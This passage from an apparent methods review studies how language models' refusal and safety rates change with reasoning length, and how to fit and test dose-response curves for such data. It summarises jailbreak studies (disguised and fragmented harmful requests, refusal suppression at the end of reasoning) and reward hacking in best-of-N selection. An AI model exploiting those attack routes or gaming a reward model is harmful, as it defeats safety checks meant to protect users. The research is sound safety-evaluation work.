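The evidence on refusal also fits poorly with a constant risk, which would produce a gradual decline in the likelihood of refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier to estimate, from a model's internal state, how likely the model was to refuse at each point in its reasoning. In models with poor safety scores, the estimate for harmful requests rose, stayed high for most of the chain and dropped sharply at the last few tokens, around the marker that closes the reasoning. Models with better safety scores showed little or no drop.

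The classifier was trained on refusals of harmful requests and replies to ordinary ones, so it may partly detect a harmful subject rather than an intention to refuse. But Yin and colleagues also disabled a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, which reduced attack success to below 10% in the poorly scoring models. So something at the end of the reasoning does seem to suppress refusal.

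If this suppression were equally strong after short and long chains, it would lower the whole curve without making it rise and then fall. But when Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short and made the model answer, the drop was smaller and the model refused more often. The drop may therefore depend on the length of the reasoning, even though it happens all at once.

### More varied answers

*Does Thinking More always Help?* attributes the shift from rising to falling accuracy to increasingly varied answers. It tests three small models, using "Wait" to lengthen the reasoning and a cap to shorten it. On 1,320 school mathematics problems, the smallest model was 82.2% accurate at its natural reasoning length, which averaged 385 tokens. Accuracy rose to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens and fell to 70.3% at 15,980, about 40 times the natural length.

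To explain this, they treat an answer as a point on a line. The model's answers follow a normal distribution with mean μ_π and variance σ_π². The reward is a bell curve centred on the best answer, μ_r, with variance σ_r². The expected reward is

1/√(2π(σ_r² + σ_π²)) × exp(−(μ_r − μ_π)² / (2(σ_r² + σ_π²))).

When the answers cluster in the wrong place, more variety lets some of them reach the area where the reward is high. With too much variety, few answers land there. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at

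σ_π² = (μ_r − μ_π)² − σ_r².

The expected reward therefore peaks at a positive variance only if (μ_r − μ_π)² > σ_r², meaning that the distance between the centre of the model's answers and the best answer exceeds the width of the reward curve. Otherwise, extra variety only lowers the reward. For example, if the distance is 3 and the reward curve has variance 1, the expected reward rises from 0.004 with no variety to 0.081 at a variance of 8, then falls to 0.038 at a variance of 99.

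In this account, the early gain is an illusion because the model's answers become more varied while its reasoning does not improve. However, the smallest model already solved 82% of the school problems at its natural length, so its answers to most of them already centred on the right one. More variety should lower accuracy on those problems, and overall accuracy could rise only if gains on the rest outweighed these losses.

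The researchers measured variety by entropy, which is zero when a model always gives the same answer and rises as its answers vary more. On a harder set of 500 problems, entropy rose from 0.02 at the natural length to 3.0 at about 16,000 tokens, while accuracy fell from 83.2% to 78.3%. Differences in the solution alone are too few to explain an entropy of 3.0. With 78.3% of answers correct, the wrong ones would have to be spread over more than a thousand different values per problem, even if entropy was measured in bits. The measure probably also counts differences in wording, which can increase without reducing accuracy.

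The formula does not easily apply to refusal. If a model refuses a request with probability q, the variance is q(1 − q), so the variance cannot change unless the refusal rate does. Randomness would push q towards 50%, which lowers the refusal rate on requests the model usually refuses and raises it on those it usually answers. The rate on any one request would move in only one direction, so the mathematics results do not show that refusal would rise and then fall.

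Researchers could test the explanation by recording the model's most common answer to each question at every budget. If that answer often changed from wrong to right during the early rise, the gain would come from better reasoning rather than variety. Hägele and colleagues found that larger assigned budgets usually made errors slightly more consistent. This counts against variety as a general explanation, although they did not lengthen the reasoning by adding "Wait".

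### Risk that builds up in visible reasoning

If each token carries a risk of at least p, Wu and colleagues' bound of 1 − (1 − p)^L means that a chain of L tokens has at most a (1 − p)^L chance of being clean. This is almost the same as exp(−pL), the second factor in the worked example, which on its own only falls as L grows. The curve could rise and then fall if researchers counted a reply as safe only when both the answer and the visible reasoning were safe, since longer reasoning can improve the answer while making unsafe text in the chain more likely.

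The risk of unsafe text may end before the chain does. Suppose the risk is 0.001 per token for the first 500 tokens, while the model interprets the request, and zero after that. The share of chains with unsafe text would rise to 39% by token 500 and then stay there.

To tell these cases apart, researchers could take the chains that still contain no unsafe text after 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens and measure what share at each point produce some in the next 1,000. If that share dropped to zero, risk would not be building up steadily.

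### Attacks that need some reasoning

Zaremba and colleagues suggest that a model needs some reasoning to follow an attacker. If so, an attack succeeds when the model has become able to follow the attacker but has not noticed the attack. As an invented example, suppose that after d tokens of reasoning the first condition holds with probability 1 − exp(−d/200) and the second with probability exp(−d/1,000). Multiplying the two gives an attack success rate that peaks at 58% near 360 tokens.

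A researcher could test whether the attack failed for lack of computation by giving the model the same task without the attack, openly asking for the correct answer times seven at the smallest budget. If the model usually succeeded, a lack of computation could not explain the attack's failure.

### Decisions made early

A curve will be flat if the model's answer is fixed before the smallest budget tested. Ri and colleagues found an early signal of refusal in models' internal states, but it became strong only near the end of the prompt, just before the reasoning began. The first word of the reasoning predicted the outcome little better than chance, so the information was in the internal state rather than the text.

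Other researchers have found similar signals. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) tested models with reasoning budgets from 500 to 8,000 tokens. Their classifier could use a model's internal state after 20 sentences to predict whether an answer given up to 50 sentences later would be safe. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict, before a model wrote any reasoning, whether it would call a software tool. When they altered the internal state along the direction that predicted the decision, behaviour changed in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and test. The early signal therefore helps cause the decision in at least some cases.

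An outcome can be predictable without being fixed, since most prompts may be easy to classify. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, sampled five reasoning chains for each of 1,946 prompts and five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain agreed much more than answers from different chains, so reasoning influenced refusal.

Yamaguchi and colleagues then took 32 prompts for which different reasoning chains led to opposite outcomes. In a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the first sentence of the chain often determined the outcome. Given a request about identity theft, the model nearly always complied when it began by trying to work out how someone might do this, and refused all 15 times when it began by saying that someone was asking how to do it.

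A budget of 100 tokens is enough for that first sentence. Wu and colleagues tested budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens, so their study could show a flat curve even if the reasoning determined every outcome. Testing budgets of 0, 10, 25 and 50 tokens would show whether the change happens below 100 tokens.

In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled more gradually on these selected prompts. This fits Fu and colleagues' finding that results improved with effort when they split harmful requests into fragments.

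This explanation for a flat curve would not fit a model whose decision forms late. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that can act or abstain, gives an example. A classifier reading the model's internal state predicted the decision with a score of 0.64 to 0.68 through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, barely above the 0.63 from text alone. At the end of the reasoning, its score was 0.976.

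### Averaging over different items

A curve for a whole test can have a different shape from the curves for its items. The invented refusal rates below show two ways this can happen.

| Items (invented) | 500 tokens | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Item A | 60% | 90% | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Item B | 30% | 60% | 90% | 60% | 30% |
| Item C | 30% | 30% | 60% | 90% | 60% |
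| **Average of A, B and C** | 40% | 60% | 70% | 60% | 40% |
| Item D | 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Item E | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| **Average of D and E** | 50% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 50% |

Items A, B and C each peak at 90%, but at different budgets, so their average curve is lower and broader. A developer who chose 2,000 tokens because the average peaks there would get only 60% on two of the three items.

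Items D and E have no turning point, yet their average rises and then falls. A turn in pooled results therefore does not show that longer reasoning first helps and then hurts on any single request. Longer reasoning may instead help on disguised requests and hurt on others.

An average can also stay flat while the individual items change. If refusal rises from 40% to 80% on half the requests as the budget grows and falls from 80% to 40% on the other half, the average stays at 60% as long as the two changes happen at the same pace.

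*Population variability in biological adaptive responses to DNA damage* used computer models of how cells respond to chemicals that damage DNA. The models could produce curves that rise steadily, stay flat up to a threshold, or dip before they rise (J-shaped curves). Simulations suggested that all three shapes could coexist within one human population.

Researchers can check whether averaging has created a turn in the curve or hidden changes in individual items by asking each item many times at every budget and plotting the items separately. Averaging cannot have produced the turn if all the items turn at about the same budget, and a flat average is not hiding changes if every item is flat. This check takes many samples, because ten answers to one item leave a standard error of up to 16 percentage points.

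### Choosing among many answers

The number of answers a system generates is a separate dose from the length of each answer. In best-of-N selection, a form of parallel scaling, a system samples N answers and returns the one that a reward model scores highest.

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study systems that first remove answers a safety filter judges unsafe. The filter misses a few. If the reward model tends to rate the missed answers highly, sampling more answers makes it more likely that one of them wins. In the simplest case, every unsafe answer that passes the filter outscores every safe one. If such answers make up a share ε of all samples, the chance of returning one is

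1 − (1 − ε)^N.

This has the same form as Wu and colleagues' bound, with answers in place of tokens. With ε = 0.01, the chance is 63% for 100 answers and 99% for 500.

Wachi and colleagues gave 714 harmful prompts to a model without extended reasoning and sampled N answers per prompt, with N up to 256. With one reward model, the unsafe share of returned answers rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. With another, it fell to 6.8%. The candidate answers, filter and safety labels were the same, so the difference at N = 256 must come from how the reward models ranked the answers.

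The change between N = 1 and N = 256 is harder to interpret because the rates leave out cases where the filter rejected every answer, and such cases become less common as N grows. At larger N, the rates may therefore include more prompts that rarely produce an acceptable answer, which could change the unsafe share regardless of how the answers are ranked.

Best-of-N selection can also make the curve rise and then fall. Wachi and colleagues cite work on reward hacking which found that selecting too strongly on an imperfect score can eventually lower true quality. This work includes a 2025 paper by Khalaf and colleagues on reward hacking at inference time (when the model is answering rather than training). The highest-scoring answer among a few samples is usually a better one, but as the number of samples grows, it is increasingly likely to be an answer that the reward model scores too highly.

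Wachi and colleagues also picked at random among the answers that passed the filter, to separate the effect of ranking from that of sampling more answers. An equal rise in the unsafe share with random picks would have ruled out ranking as the cause. With the first reward model, however, the unsafe share was higher under best-of-N selection than under random selection, and the gap grew as N increased.

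## Fitting a curve to safety results

The mechanisms above would produce different shapes, including a flat line, a plateau and a peak. A researcher can compare these shapes with the data by fitting a formula for each one. Most of the methods below come from drug trials and toxicology. Safety studies of reasoning models have mostly reported a rate at each budget or a single slope.

### From counts to a model

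Suppose a tester puts 100 requests (items) to a model, ten times each at every budget. The raw data are counts of safe answers, as in these invented rows:

| Item (invented) | 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openly harmful request | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Disguised request | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Request split into fragments | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

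A binomial model with item effects treats them as

yᵢⱼ ~ Binomial(nᵢⱼ, pᵢⱼ), with ln(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = αᵢ + g(dⱼ).

Here yᵢⱼ is the number of safe answers to item i at budget j, nᵢⱼ is the number of attempts, and pᵢⱼ is the chance that one answer is safe. The logarithm on the left is the logit, or log-odds, which keeps the fitted chance between 0 and 1. The item effect αᵢ is high for items that the model nearly always handles safely, and averages zero across items. The function g is the dose-response curve. A rise of 1 in g takes an item from 50% to 73% safe, but an item at 95% rises only to 98%.

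Without αᵢ, the model would treat ten answers to one item as if they came from ten different items. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how much this matters when language models judge whether an answer matches a reference. They collected ten judgements per item from seven open-weight models. On the balanced half of their test, the correlation ρ between two judgements of the same item was between 0.50 and 0.93. The number of independent judgements that N repeats are worth is

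N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

so ten repeats were worth only 1.07 to 1.81. More repeats barely help, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ.

Repeated safety tests may have a different correlation, but the same calculation applies. If ρ is 0.5, the 1,000 answers at each budget give about as much information as 182 independent ones. A safe rate of 70% then has a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, rather than the 1.4 you would get by treating all 1,000 answers as independent.

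Comparisons between budgets are more precise than this suggests, because the same items appear at every budget and their differences in difficulty cancel out. If all items shifted by the same number of points, the difference between two budgets would have a standard error of about 1.4 points. Treating all the answers as independent would give 2.0, and treating the two budgets as separate sets of items would give 4.8. If longer reasoning helps on some items and hurts on others, the true error is larger than 1.4, and the model should let both the height and the slope of the curve vary by item.

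An alternative is to leave out the item effects and correct the standard errors afterwards. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for clustered standard errors. A cluster counts as one observation if its answers always agree, and the correction disappears if they are unrelated. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used this approach in a pilot with 20 items, because 20 items give little information about how much items vary. It planned to check the results using a model with item effects once it had at least 480 items. Clustered standard errors can be too small when there are few clusters. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a Bayesian model with clusters did better than the simpler intervals on small tests.

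A model with item effects estimates the curve for a typical item, while a model without them estimates the curve for the average over all items, which is flatter on the logit scale. If the item effects have a standard deviation of 2, raising every item's log-odds by 1 raises the log-odds of the average probability by about 0.65. Both are valid, but a researcher comparing two studies needs to know which curve each one reports.

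A very safe model may give only safe answers at some budget. The estimated log-odds there are then infinite and an ordinary fit breaks down, a problem called separation. *Randomization‐Based Inference for MCP‐Mod* (Pin, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations of a drug trial with a yes-or-no outcome. Separation occurred in 18% of the simulations with 49 patients and in none with 490. The paper recommends Firth's method, a penalised fit that always gives finite estimates.

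### Formulas for the curve

The table lists common choices for g. The dose d is in tokens and is greater than zero.

| Curve | g(d) | Can it turn? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emax | E₀ + Emax × d / (ED50 + d) | No |
| Hill | E₀ + Emax × dʰ / (ED50ʰ + dʰ) | No |
| Quadratic in log dose | β₀ + β₁ ln d + β₂ (ln d)² | Once |
| Brain-Cousens | L + (E₀ − L + f × d) / (1 + (d/e)ᵇ) | Once |
| Cedergreen | L + (E₀ − L + f × exp(−1/dᵃ)) / (1 + (d/e)ᵇ) | Once or twice |
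| Spline | Polynomial pieces joined at chosen doses | Any number of times |
| One-peak regression | No formula: rises to one tested dose, then falls | Once |

The Emax curve has three parameters. E₀ is the response as the dose approaches zero, Emax is the largest change the dose can produce (negative for a falling curve), and ED50 is the dose that produces half of that change. The Hill curve adds h, which sets how steep the curve is around ED50, and becomes the Emax curve when h is 1. Both curves can only rise or only fall, so fitting them to data that rise and then fall gives a plateau through the middle. The plateau also can't be estimated reliably when the largest budget is well below ED50. The Emax curve is then almost a straight line with slope Emax/ED50, so doubling both parameters changes little, and a small early plateau fits the data about as well as a large late one.

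In a **quadratic in log dose**, β₁ and β₂ set the slope and the bend. The curve turns where ln d = −β₁/(2β₂), at a peak if β₂ is negative and at a trough if it is positive. The quadratic is easy to fit, but it has a turning point unless β₂ is exactly zero, so it can show a false reversal. Suppose the true curve is an Emax curve with an ED50 of 250 tokens, and a researcher tests seven budgets, doubling from 250 to 16,000. A quadratic fitted to the exact log-odds by least squares peaks at about 10,800 tokens, although the true curve never falls. The fitted decline from the peak to 16,000 tokens is tiny, but it grows quickly if anyone extends the curve to larger budgets.

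Weed scientists use the Brain-Cousens and Cedergreen curves to model hormesis, in which a low dose of a poison stimulates growth and a high dose suppresses it. In both formulas, L is the response at very large doses and b controls how steeply the curve falls after its peak. The parameter e helps set the dose at which the curve falls, but has no simple meaning. The size of the low-dose rise depends on f, and both formulas reduce to a Hill curve when f is zero. In the Cedergreen formula, a controls how quickly the rise begins.

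The Brain-Cousens curve needs b to be greater than 1, because otherwise the term f × d grows at least as fast as the denominator and the curve does not approach L at high doses. The Cedergreen curve avoids this restriction but has one more parameter, a. Belz and Piepho (2012) say in *Modeling Effective Dosages in Hormetic Dose-Response Studies* that researchers usually have to fix a in advance because they rarely have enough data to estimate it.

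Ritz, Baty and colleagues (2015), in *Dose-Response Analysis Using R*, warn that both curves are sensitive to the units of the dose. With a = 0.5 and the dose in tokens, the Cedergreen term exp(−1/dᵃ) barely changes, rising from 0.94 at 250 tokens to 0.99 at 16,000. With the dose in thousands of tokens, it rises from 0.14 to 0.78 over the same range. Ritz and colleagues also note that the standard versions describe only curves that trend downward overall. A safe rate that rises from 40% to 90% and then falls to 80% trends upward overall.

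A dose range that stops too early also makes these curves harder to fit reliably. Abbaraju, Robinson and Weiser (2023), in *Modeling Biphasic, Non-Sigmoidal Dose-Response Relationships*, fitted the Brain-Cousens and Cedergreen curves to five sets of biochemical measurements. In one set, the highest doses did not reach the bottom of the fall. For that set, the Cedergreen fit failed, and the Brain-Cousens fit looked good but left the steepness of the fall and the half-effect dose uncertain.

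The choice between the two curves can greatly change the estimated doses. Belz and Piepho fitted both to 23 sets of data on plant growth. They judged one curve better than the other in 14 sets, both equally good in eight, and neither adequate in one. The curves' estimates of important doses differed by at most 26% where both worked, but by as much as 1,768% where one was unsuitable.

Some of these judgements of suitability are debatable. In five data sets, the Cedergreen curve fit the data better but showed no significant rise at low doses. Belz and Piepho preferred the Brain-Cousens curve partly because it did show one, though they acknowledge that judging by fit alone might favour the Cedergreen curve. A safety researcher who chose curves this way would find too many turning points.

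A spline can follow almost any shape, so researchers usually add a penalty for bending to keep it from fitting noise. With only five reasoning budgets, that penalty largely determines whether the curve turns. The spline's parameters have no direct meaning, so the researcher has to read the turning point off the fitted curve.

**One-peak regression** assumes only that the response rises up to one tested budget and falls after it. It tries each budget as the peak, averages neighbouring results that are in the wrong order, and keeps the best fit. In Zaremba and colleagues' experiment with human attackers, for example, the average number of attempts per success rose with the level of reasoning except for a small dip in the middle (16.8, 15.6 and 15.9 at levels 2 to 4). The best fit puts the peak at the last level and replaces these three values with their average, 16.1. The peak can fall at either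 end, so the method allows for monotonic curves. But it can place the peak only at a tested budget, and it tends to overestimate the peak's height because chance partly determines which budget comes out highest.

### Potency and efficacy

Pharmacologists distinguish a drug's potency, which is how small a dose produces a given effect, from its efficacy, which is the largest effect it can produce. In the Emax curve, ED50 measures potency and Emax measures efficacy. The invented models below gain the same amount of safety from 1,000 reasoning tokens, but for different reasons. For simplicity, the gains are in percentage points.

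| Invented model | Emax | ED50 | Gain at 1,000 tokens | Gain at 8,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20 points | 1,000 tokens | 10 points | 18 points |
| B | 40 points | 3,000 tokens | 10 points | 29 points |

A test at 1,000 tokens alone would rate them equal. A larger budget is worth much more for model B.

Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, shows with real data how testing only a single dose can mislead. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed direction to its internal state, and the dose is the strength of that addition. Pinto measured whole dose-response curves for the same models in ordinary chat and working as agents.

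For Llama-3.1-8B, the midpoint of the curve (the equivalent of ED50) rose from 4.8 in chat to 5.9 as an agent, so steering became less potent. In one of the tests on Qwen2.5-7B, the midpoint fell from 33.0 to 20.6, so steering became more potent. Llama's shift is less certain than Qwen's because its confidence interval just included zero under a stricter rule for excluding high doses. Although the midpoints moved in opposite directions, at one dose for each model the ratio of the agent effect to the chat effect was almost the same, at 1.00 for Llama and 1.04 for Qwen. The ratio also depended heavily on the dose, ranging from 0.07 to 1.11 for Llama.

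The upper limits of the fitted curves were nearly equal in chat and agent use, but Pinto does not conclude that efficacy was equal. In some tests, the model had stopped refusing altogether at the upper limit, so the curves could not show any further effect. A safe rate near 100% hides differences in efficacy in the same way.

The same question applies to Fu and colleagues' results for harmful requests split across a document. At high effort, GPT-oss-120b was safe in 63% of cases with 64,000 tokens of surrounding text and 92% with none. The long text may lower the potency of reasoning, in which case enough reasoning would restore the safe rate to about 92%. Or it may lower efficacy, in which case the rate would level off below 92%. Three effort levels are not enough to distinguish these possibilities, because the safe rate with the long text was still rising at the highest level.

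A midpoint means little if the curve rises and then falls, since the curve can cross its halfway level twice. In Pinto's test of OLMo-2-7B as an agent, the response climbed to 0.995 at a dose of 30 and dropped to −0.005 at 43, where almost none of the output was coherent. The fitting program fitted a falling curve to the drop and put the midpoint at 37. That midpoint made steering look 20 units less potent than in chat, while the dose at which the response first crossed the halfway level made it look 3.6 units more potent. Pinto excluded the case. The midpoint of a safety curve could mislead in a similar way if the largest reasoning budgets produced loops or truncated answers.

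### When reasoning is off

A curve in log dose cannot include a model that does not reason, because its dose is zero and the logarithm of zero is undefined. A common workaround is to add a small constant to every dose. In *Planning and Analyzing Dose Finding Experiments*, the manual for a widely used statistics package, Bornkamp, Pinheiro and colleagues set this constant to 1% of the largest dose by default.

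The constant added to each budget before taking logs is arbitrary, but it can change the slope and bend of the fitted curve. If the budgets run from 0 to 16,000 tokens and the smallest positive one is 500, adding 1 token makes the distance from 0 to 500 on the log scale 1.8 times the distance from 500 to 16,000. Adding 160 tokens makes it only 0.44 times as long.

Switching reasoning on may also change more than the dose. It can change the prompt, and the model may have learned different habits for its two modes. Yuan and colleagues found that a request to reason can change a model's choice before it has written any reasoning. A better model therefore gives the switch its own term:

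ln(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = αᵢ + μ + zⱼ × [γ + β₁ ln(dⱼ/1,000) + β₂ (ln(dⱼ/1,000))²].

Here zⱼ is 0 with reasoning off and 1 with it on, so the terms in square brackets apply only when it is on. μ is the average log-odds without reasoning, and γ is the change from no reasoning to 1,000 tokens. The other two terms describe the curve over positive doses. The reference dose of 1,000 tokens is arbitrary, and changing it changes γ but not the fitted curve.

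So γ combines the effect of the switch with that of the first 1,000 tokens. An Emax curve for the positive doses would separate them in principle, because it is zero at a dose of zero. But if the smallest positive budget is 1,000 tokens and ED50 is 50 tokens, nearly all the benefit of reasoning will look like an effect of the switch. Separating the two in practice requires data from very small budgets.

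Using a separate term for results with reasoning off can also change whether a curve counts as non-monotonic. In Kou and colleagues' study of the word "some", Qwen3-8B's share of "not all" readings was well above its no-reasoning level at 128 tokens, lower at 512 and lower still at 1,024. The curve rises and then falls if the no-reasoning result is included, but only falls across the three positive doses. A report of a turning point should therefore state whether it depends on the results with reasoning off.

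### A good fit is not enough

Han, Qian and colleagues provide a published example of a fitted curve related to safety. In *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior* (2025), they introduce SafeSwitch, a system that uses small classifiers to read a model's internal state and predict whether it is about to produce something unsafe. If so, SafeSwitch steers the model towards refusing. They measured the classifiers' F1 score against the amount of computation the model had done before the reading, and fitted

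F = U − A / 2^(T/B).

T is the number of passes through the model's layers, including partial passes as fractions. U is the score the curve approaches, A is how far the curve is below U at T = 0, and each additional B units of computation halve the remaining distance. R², the share of the variation the curve explains, was between 0.957 and 0.992 for four models.

This curve describes how well a classifier predicts unsafe output from a few tokens' worth of computation, not how safely a model behaves after long reasoning. The published coefficients also need checking before reuse. For Yi-1.5-9B, A is 0.0089 and U is 87.36, so if both are in percentage points, the whole curve rises by less than a hundredth of a point.

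With A and B positive, the formula can only rise, and Han and colleagues report no alternative formula that can rise and then fall. The high R² therefore shows that a saturating curve fits the scores well, but not that it fits better than a curve with a peak. When they tested the complete SafeSwitch system, moving the reading from three generated tokens to five produced gains that were "marginal or even negative".

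A monotonic formula can fit the measured rates very well even when the true curve changes direction. The worked example in the previous section gave refusal rates of 39%, 62%, 82%, 89% and 82% at 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens. Fitting the SafeSwitch formula to these five rates gives an R² of 0.98 and a plateau at 86%. At 16,000 tokens, the formula predicts 86%, but the true rate in the example is 45%.

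In Belz and Piepho's plant data, neither hormesis curve could describe one data set in which two doses had clearly increased growth. Both curves largely missed the increase, yet both had an R²-like score of 0.934. Abbaraju and colleagues report R² because it is familiar, but note that statisticians generally advise against it for nonlinear curves.

A fairer comparison fits several formulas to the same data and penalises the more flexible ones. The Akaike information criterion does this with

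AIC = 2k − 2 ln(likelihood),

where k is the number of parameters and lower values are better. The likelihood has to allow for repeated answers. If the answers are worth only a fifth as many independent ones, a model that ignores this will exaggerate the difference in log-likelihood between two curves about fivefold. It may then favour a peak that comes from a handful of unusual items.

### Choosing the candidates in advance

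Drug trials often use MCP-Mod (multiple comparison procedure and modelling), which Bretz, Pinheiro and Branson (2005) introduced in *Combining Multiple Comparisons and Modeling Techniques in Dose-Response Studies*. According to Pin and colleagues, both the European and American drug regulators recognise it. The method has two stages, and researchers must choose the candidate curve shapes before they see the data.

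The first stage tests whether the response depends on the dose. Each candidate shape determines a set of weights, called a contrast, that add up to zero and best detect that shape. If the estimates at all doses are independent and equally precise, the weights are the candidate's values minus their average. For a peak with values 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0, the weights are −0.8, 0.2, 1.2, 0.2 and −0.8.

Suppose the safe rates at five budgets are 55%, 69%, 79%, 71% and 52%, each with a standard error of 0.2 on the log-odds scale. The contrast for the peak is 5.1 standard errors above zero, while the contrast for a straight line is 0.2 below. A researcher who tested only a straight line would conclude that the budget has no effect. MCP-Mod tests several candidate shapes, takes the largest result, and raises the significance threshold to account for the number of tests.

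In the second stage, the researchers drop the shapes that were not significant, fit the rest to the data, and use the best one or an average of them. For example, the trial in *Efficacy and safety of eliapixant in endometriosis-associated pelvic pain* planned to test four candidate models, then use the best-fitting one to estimate the curve and the minimum effective dose.

The original method assumed independent, normally distributed responses. Pinheiro, Bornkamp and colleagues (2013), in *Model-based dose finding under model uncertainty using general parametric models*, extended it to binary outcomes and repeated measurements, which makes it suitable in principle for reasoning budgets. The researcher first estimates a separate log-odds value for each dose, along with a matrix S of the estimates' variances and covariances. The researcher then chooses the curve's parameters to minimise

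(m − g)ᵀ S⁻¹ (m − g),

where m is the list of estimates and g is the list of values that the curve predicts. Since the same items appear at every budget, the estimates tend to be too high or too low together, and S accounts for this.

A safety study would need a broader set of candidate curves than most drug trials. Drug researchers usually expect a benefit and test in one direction, but reasoning may make a model more or less safe. The set should therefore include curves that rise or fall to a plateau, as well as curves with a peak or a trough. If all the candidates are monotonic, the final curve will be too, whatever the data look like.

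A significant first stage shows only that the response is not flat. Showing that the curve turns requires a separate test, even if the peaked shape gave the largest result. Koenig, Krasnozhon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Closed MCP‐Mod for Pairwise Comparisons of Several Doses With a Control* that a significant first stage also does not show that any particular dose works.

Ritz and colleagues prefer averaging over plausible curves to choosing one, unless earlier knowledge singles out a curve. Each curve's weight is proportional to exp(−Δ/2), where Δ is the amount by which its AIC exceeds the lowest. Suppose a quadratic has the lowest AIC and an Emax curve's AIC is 1.6 higher, which gives them weights of 0.69 and 0.31. If the quadratic predicts a safe rate of 70% at 16,000 tokens and the Emax curve predicts 88%, the weighted average is 76%. A researcher should report the separate predictions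 alongside the average, because the average alone hides that the curves differ on whether safety declines.

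## Testing whether a curve really changes direction

Suppose a researcher reports that a model is safest with a budget of 4,000 reasoning tokens, because longer reasoning leads it astray. That report makes three claims: the safe rate depends on the budget, it falls as well as rises, and it falls for the stated reason. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the first stage of MCP-Mod supports only the first. More and colleagues assess chemicals in the same order, first looking for any effect and then examining its shape, and they judge biological plausibility separately. They also warn that monotonic and non-monotonic formulas often fit the same data about equally well.

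The invented safe rates from the MCP-Mod example (55%, 69%, 79%, 71% and 52%) can serve as a test case. Suppose the budget doubles at each step from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens, and the rates have independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.2 on the log-odds scale.

### Why a significant bend is not enough

Researchers usually fit a quadratic and check that the squared term is significant and that its turning point lies within the data. Lind and Mehlum (2010), in *The Appropriate Test for a U-Shaped Relationship*, argue that this test is flawed. The squared term measures how much a curve bends, and a curve that rises steeply and then levels off also bends. A quadratic fitted to such a curve can have a false peak inside the range tested, as in the Emax example in the previous section. Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, reports that in some realistic situations, such as when the true relationship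 is y = log(x), quadratic regression produces a false U shape every time.

One way to summarise the evidence from a quadratic is *bootstrapping*, in which the researcher redraws the data at random many times, refits the curve each time, and counts how often it has the predicted shape. *Bootstrapping Confidence Levels for Hypotheses about Quadratic (U-Shaped) Regression Models* (2009) recommends this because a quadratic has two p-values, one for each term, which makes the overall support for a U hard to judge. Bootstrapping gives a single confidence level, which is easier to read but still depends on the quadratic describing the curve reasonably well.

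### Slopes at both ends

Lind and Mehlum test the slope of the fitted curve at the two ends of the range. For a quadratic in x = ln d, an inverted U requires

β₁ + 2β₂x_low > 0 and β₁ + 2β₂x_high < 0.

The researcher runs a one-sided test of each condition and reports a turn only if both are significant at the chosen level. Because both tests must succeed, the level needs no correction for multiple testing. An equivalent test at the 5% level is to check that the whole 90% confidence interval for the turning point lies within the range of doses.

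Their working paper, *With or Without U?* (2007), applies the test to the Kuznets curve, the idea that inequality first rises and then falls as countries grow richer. The data are 232 observations from 29 countries. Both terms of the quadratic are significant, with t-values of 2.77 and 2.89, but the slope at the rich end is only 1.85 standard errors below zero (p = 0.03). The evidence for a turn is weaker than the usual check suggests because few of the data lie far beyond the peak.

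In the invented safety example, the fitted log-odds rise by 1.07 per doubling at 1,000 tokens and fall by 1.10 per doubling at 16,000. These slopes are 4.8 and 4.9 standard errors from zero, so the curve easily passes the test for a change in direction.

The test assumes that the curve has at most one turning point and that the researcher has chosen the right formula. Simonsohn objects that with a quadratic, the result is valid only if the true relationship is quadratic. In the Emax example, with its seven budgets up to 16,000 tokens, collecting more data makes the test more likely to report a turn that does not exist. Suppose Emax is 3 on the log-odds scale. If each budget's log-odds has a standard error of 0.1, the fitted slope at 16,000 tokens is on average only 0.8 standard errors below zero, and the test will usually find no turn. If more data reduces that standard error to 0.02, the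 slope is on average 4 standard errors below zero, and the test will almost always report a turn.

### Two separate lines

Simonsohn's alternative, published in 2018 as *Two Lines*, fits one straight line to the low doses and another to the high doses. The researcher reports a turn if the slopes have opposite signs and both are significant. The lines don't have to match the curve's true shape, since each only estimates the average slope over its part of the range. However, they must not be forced to meet at the breakpoint, because each slope would then depend on the data on the other side, which can produce many false positives.

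Choosing the breakpoint is the hard part. Simonsohn sets it with a "Robin Hood" procedure, which moves it to strengthen the weaker line at the expense of the stronger one. In the invented example, only two splits leave at least two budgets on each side. Splitting after the second budget gives slopes 2.1 and −4.4 standard errors from zero, and splitting after the third gives 4.0 and −2.9. Both splits support a turn, but the later one is better because its weaker slope is 2.9 standard errors from zero rather than 2.1.

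Yair Heller found a case in which the method reported false turns about 20% of the time, because the data were noisier in one part of the range than in the other. Simonsohn fixed this with robust standard errors, which allow the noise to vary. Safety data need the same correction, since a safe rate near 50% varies more from sample to sample than one near 95%.

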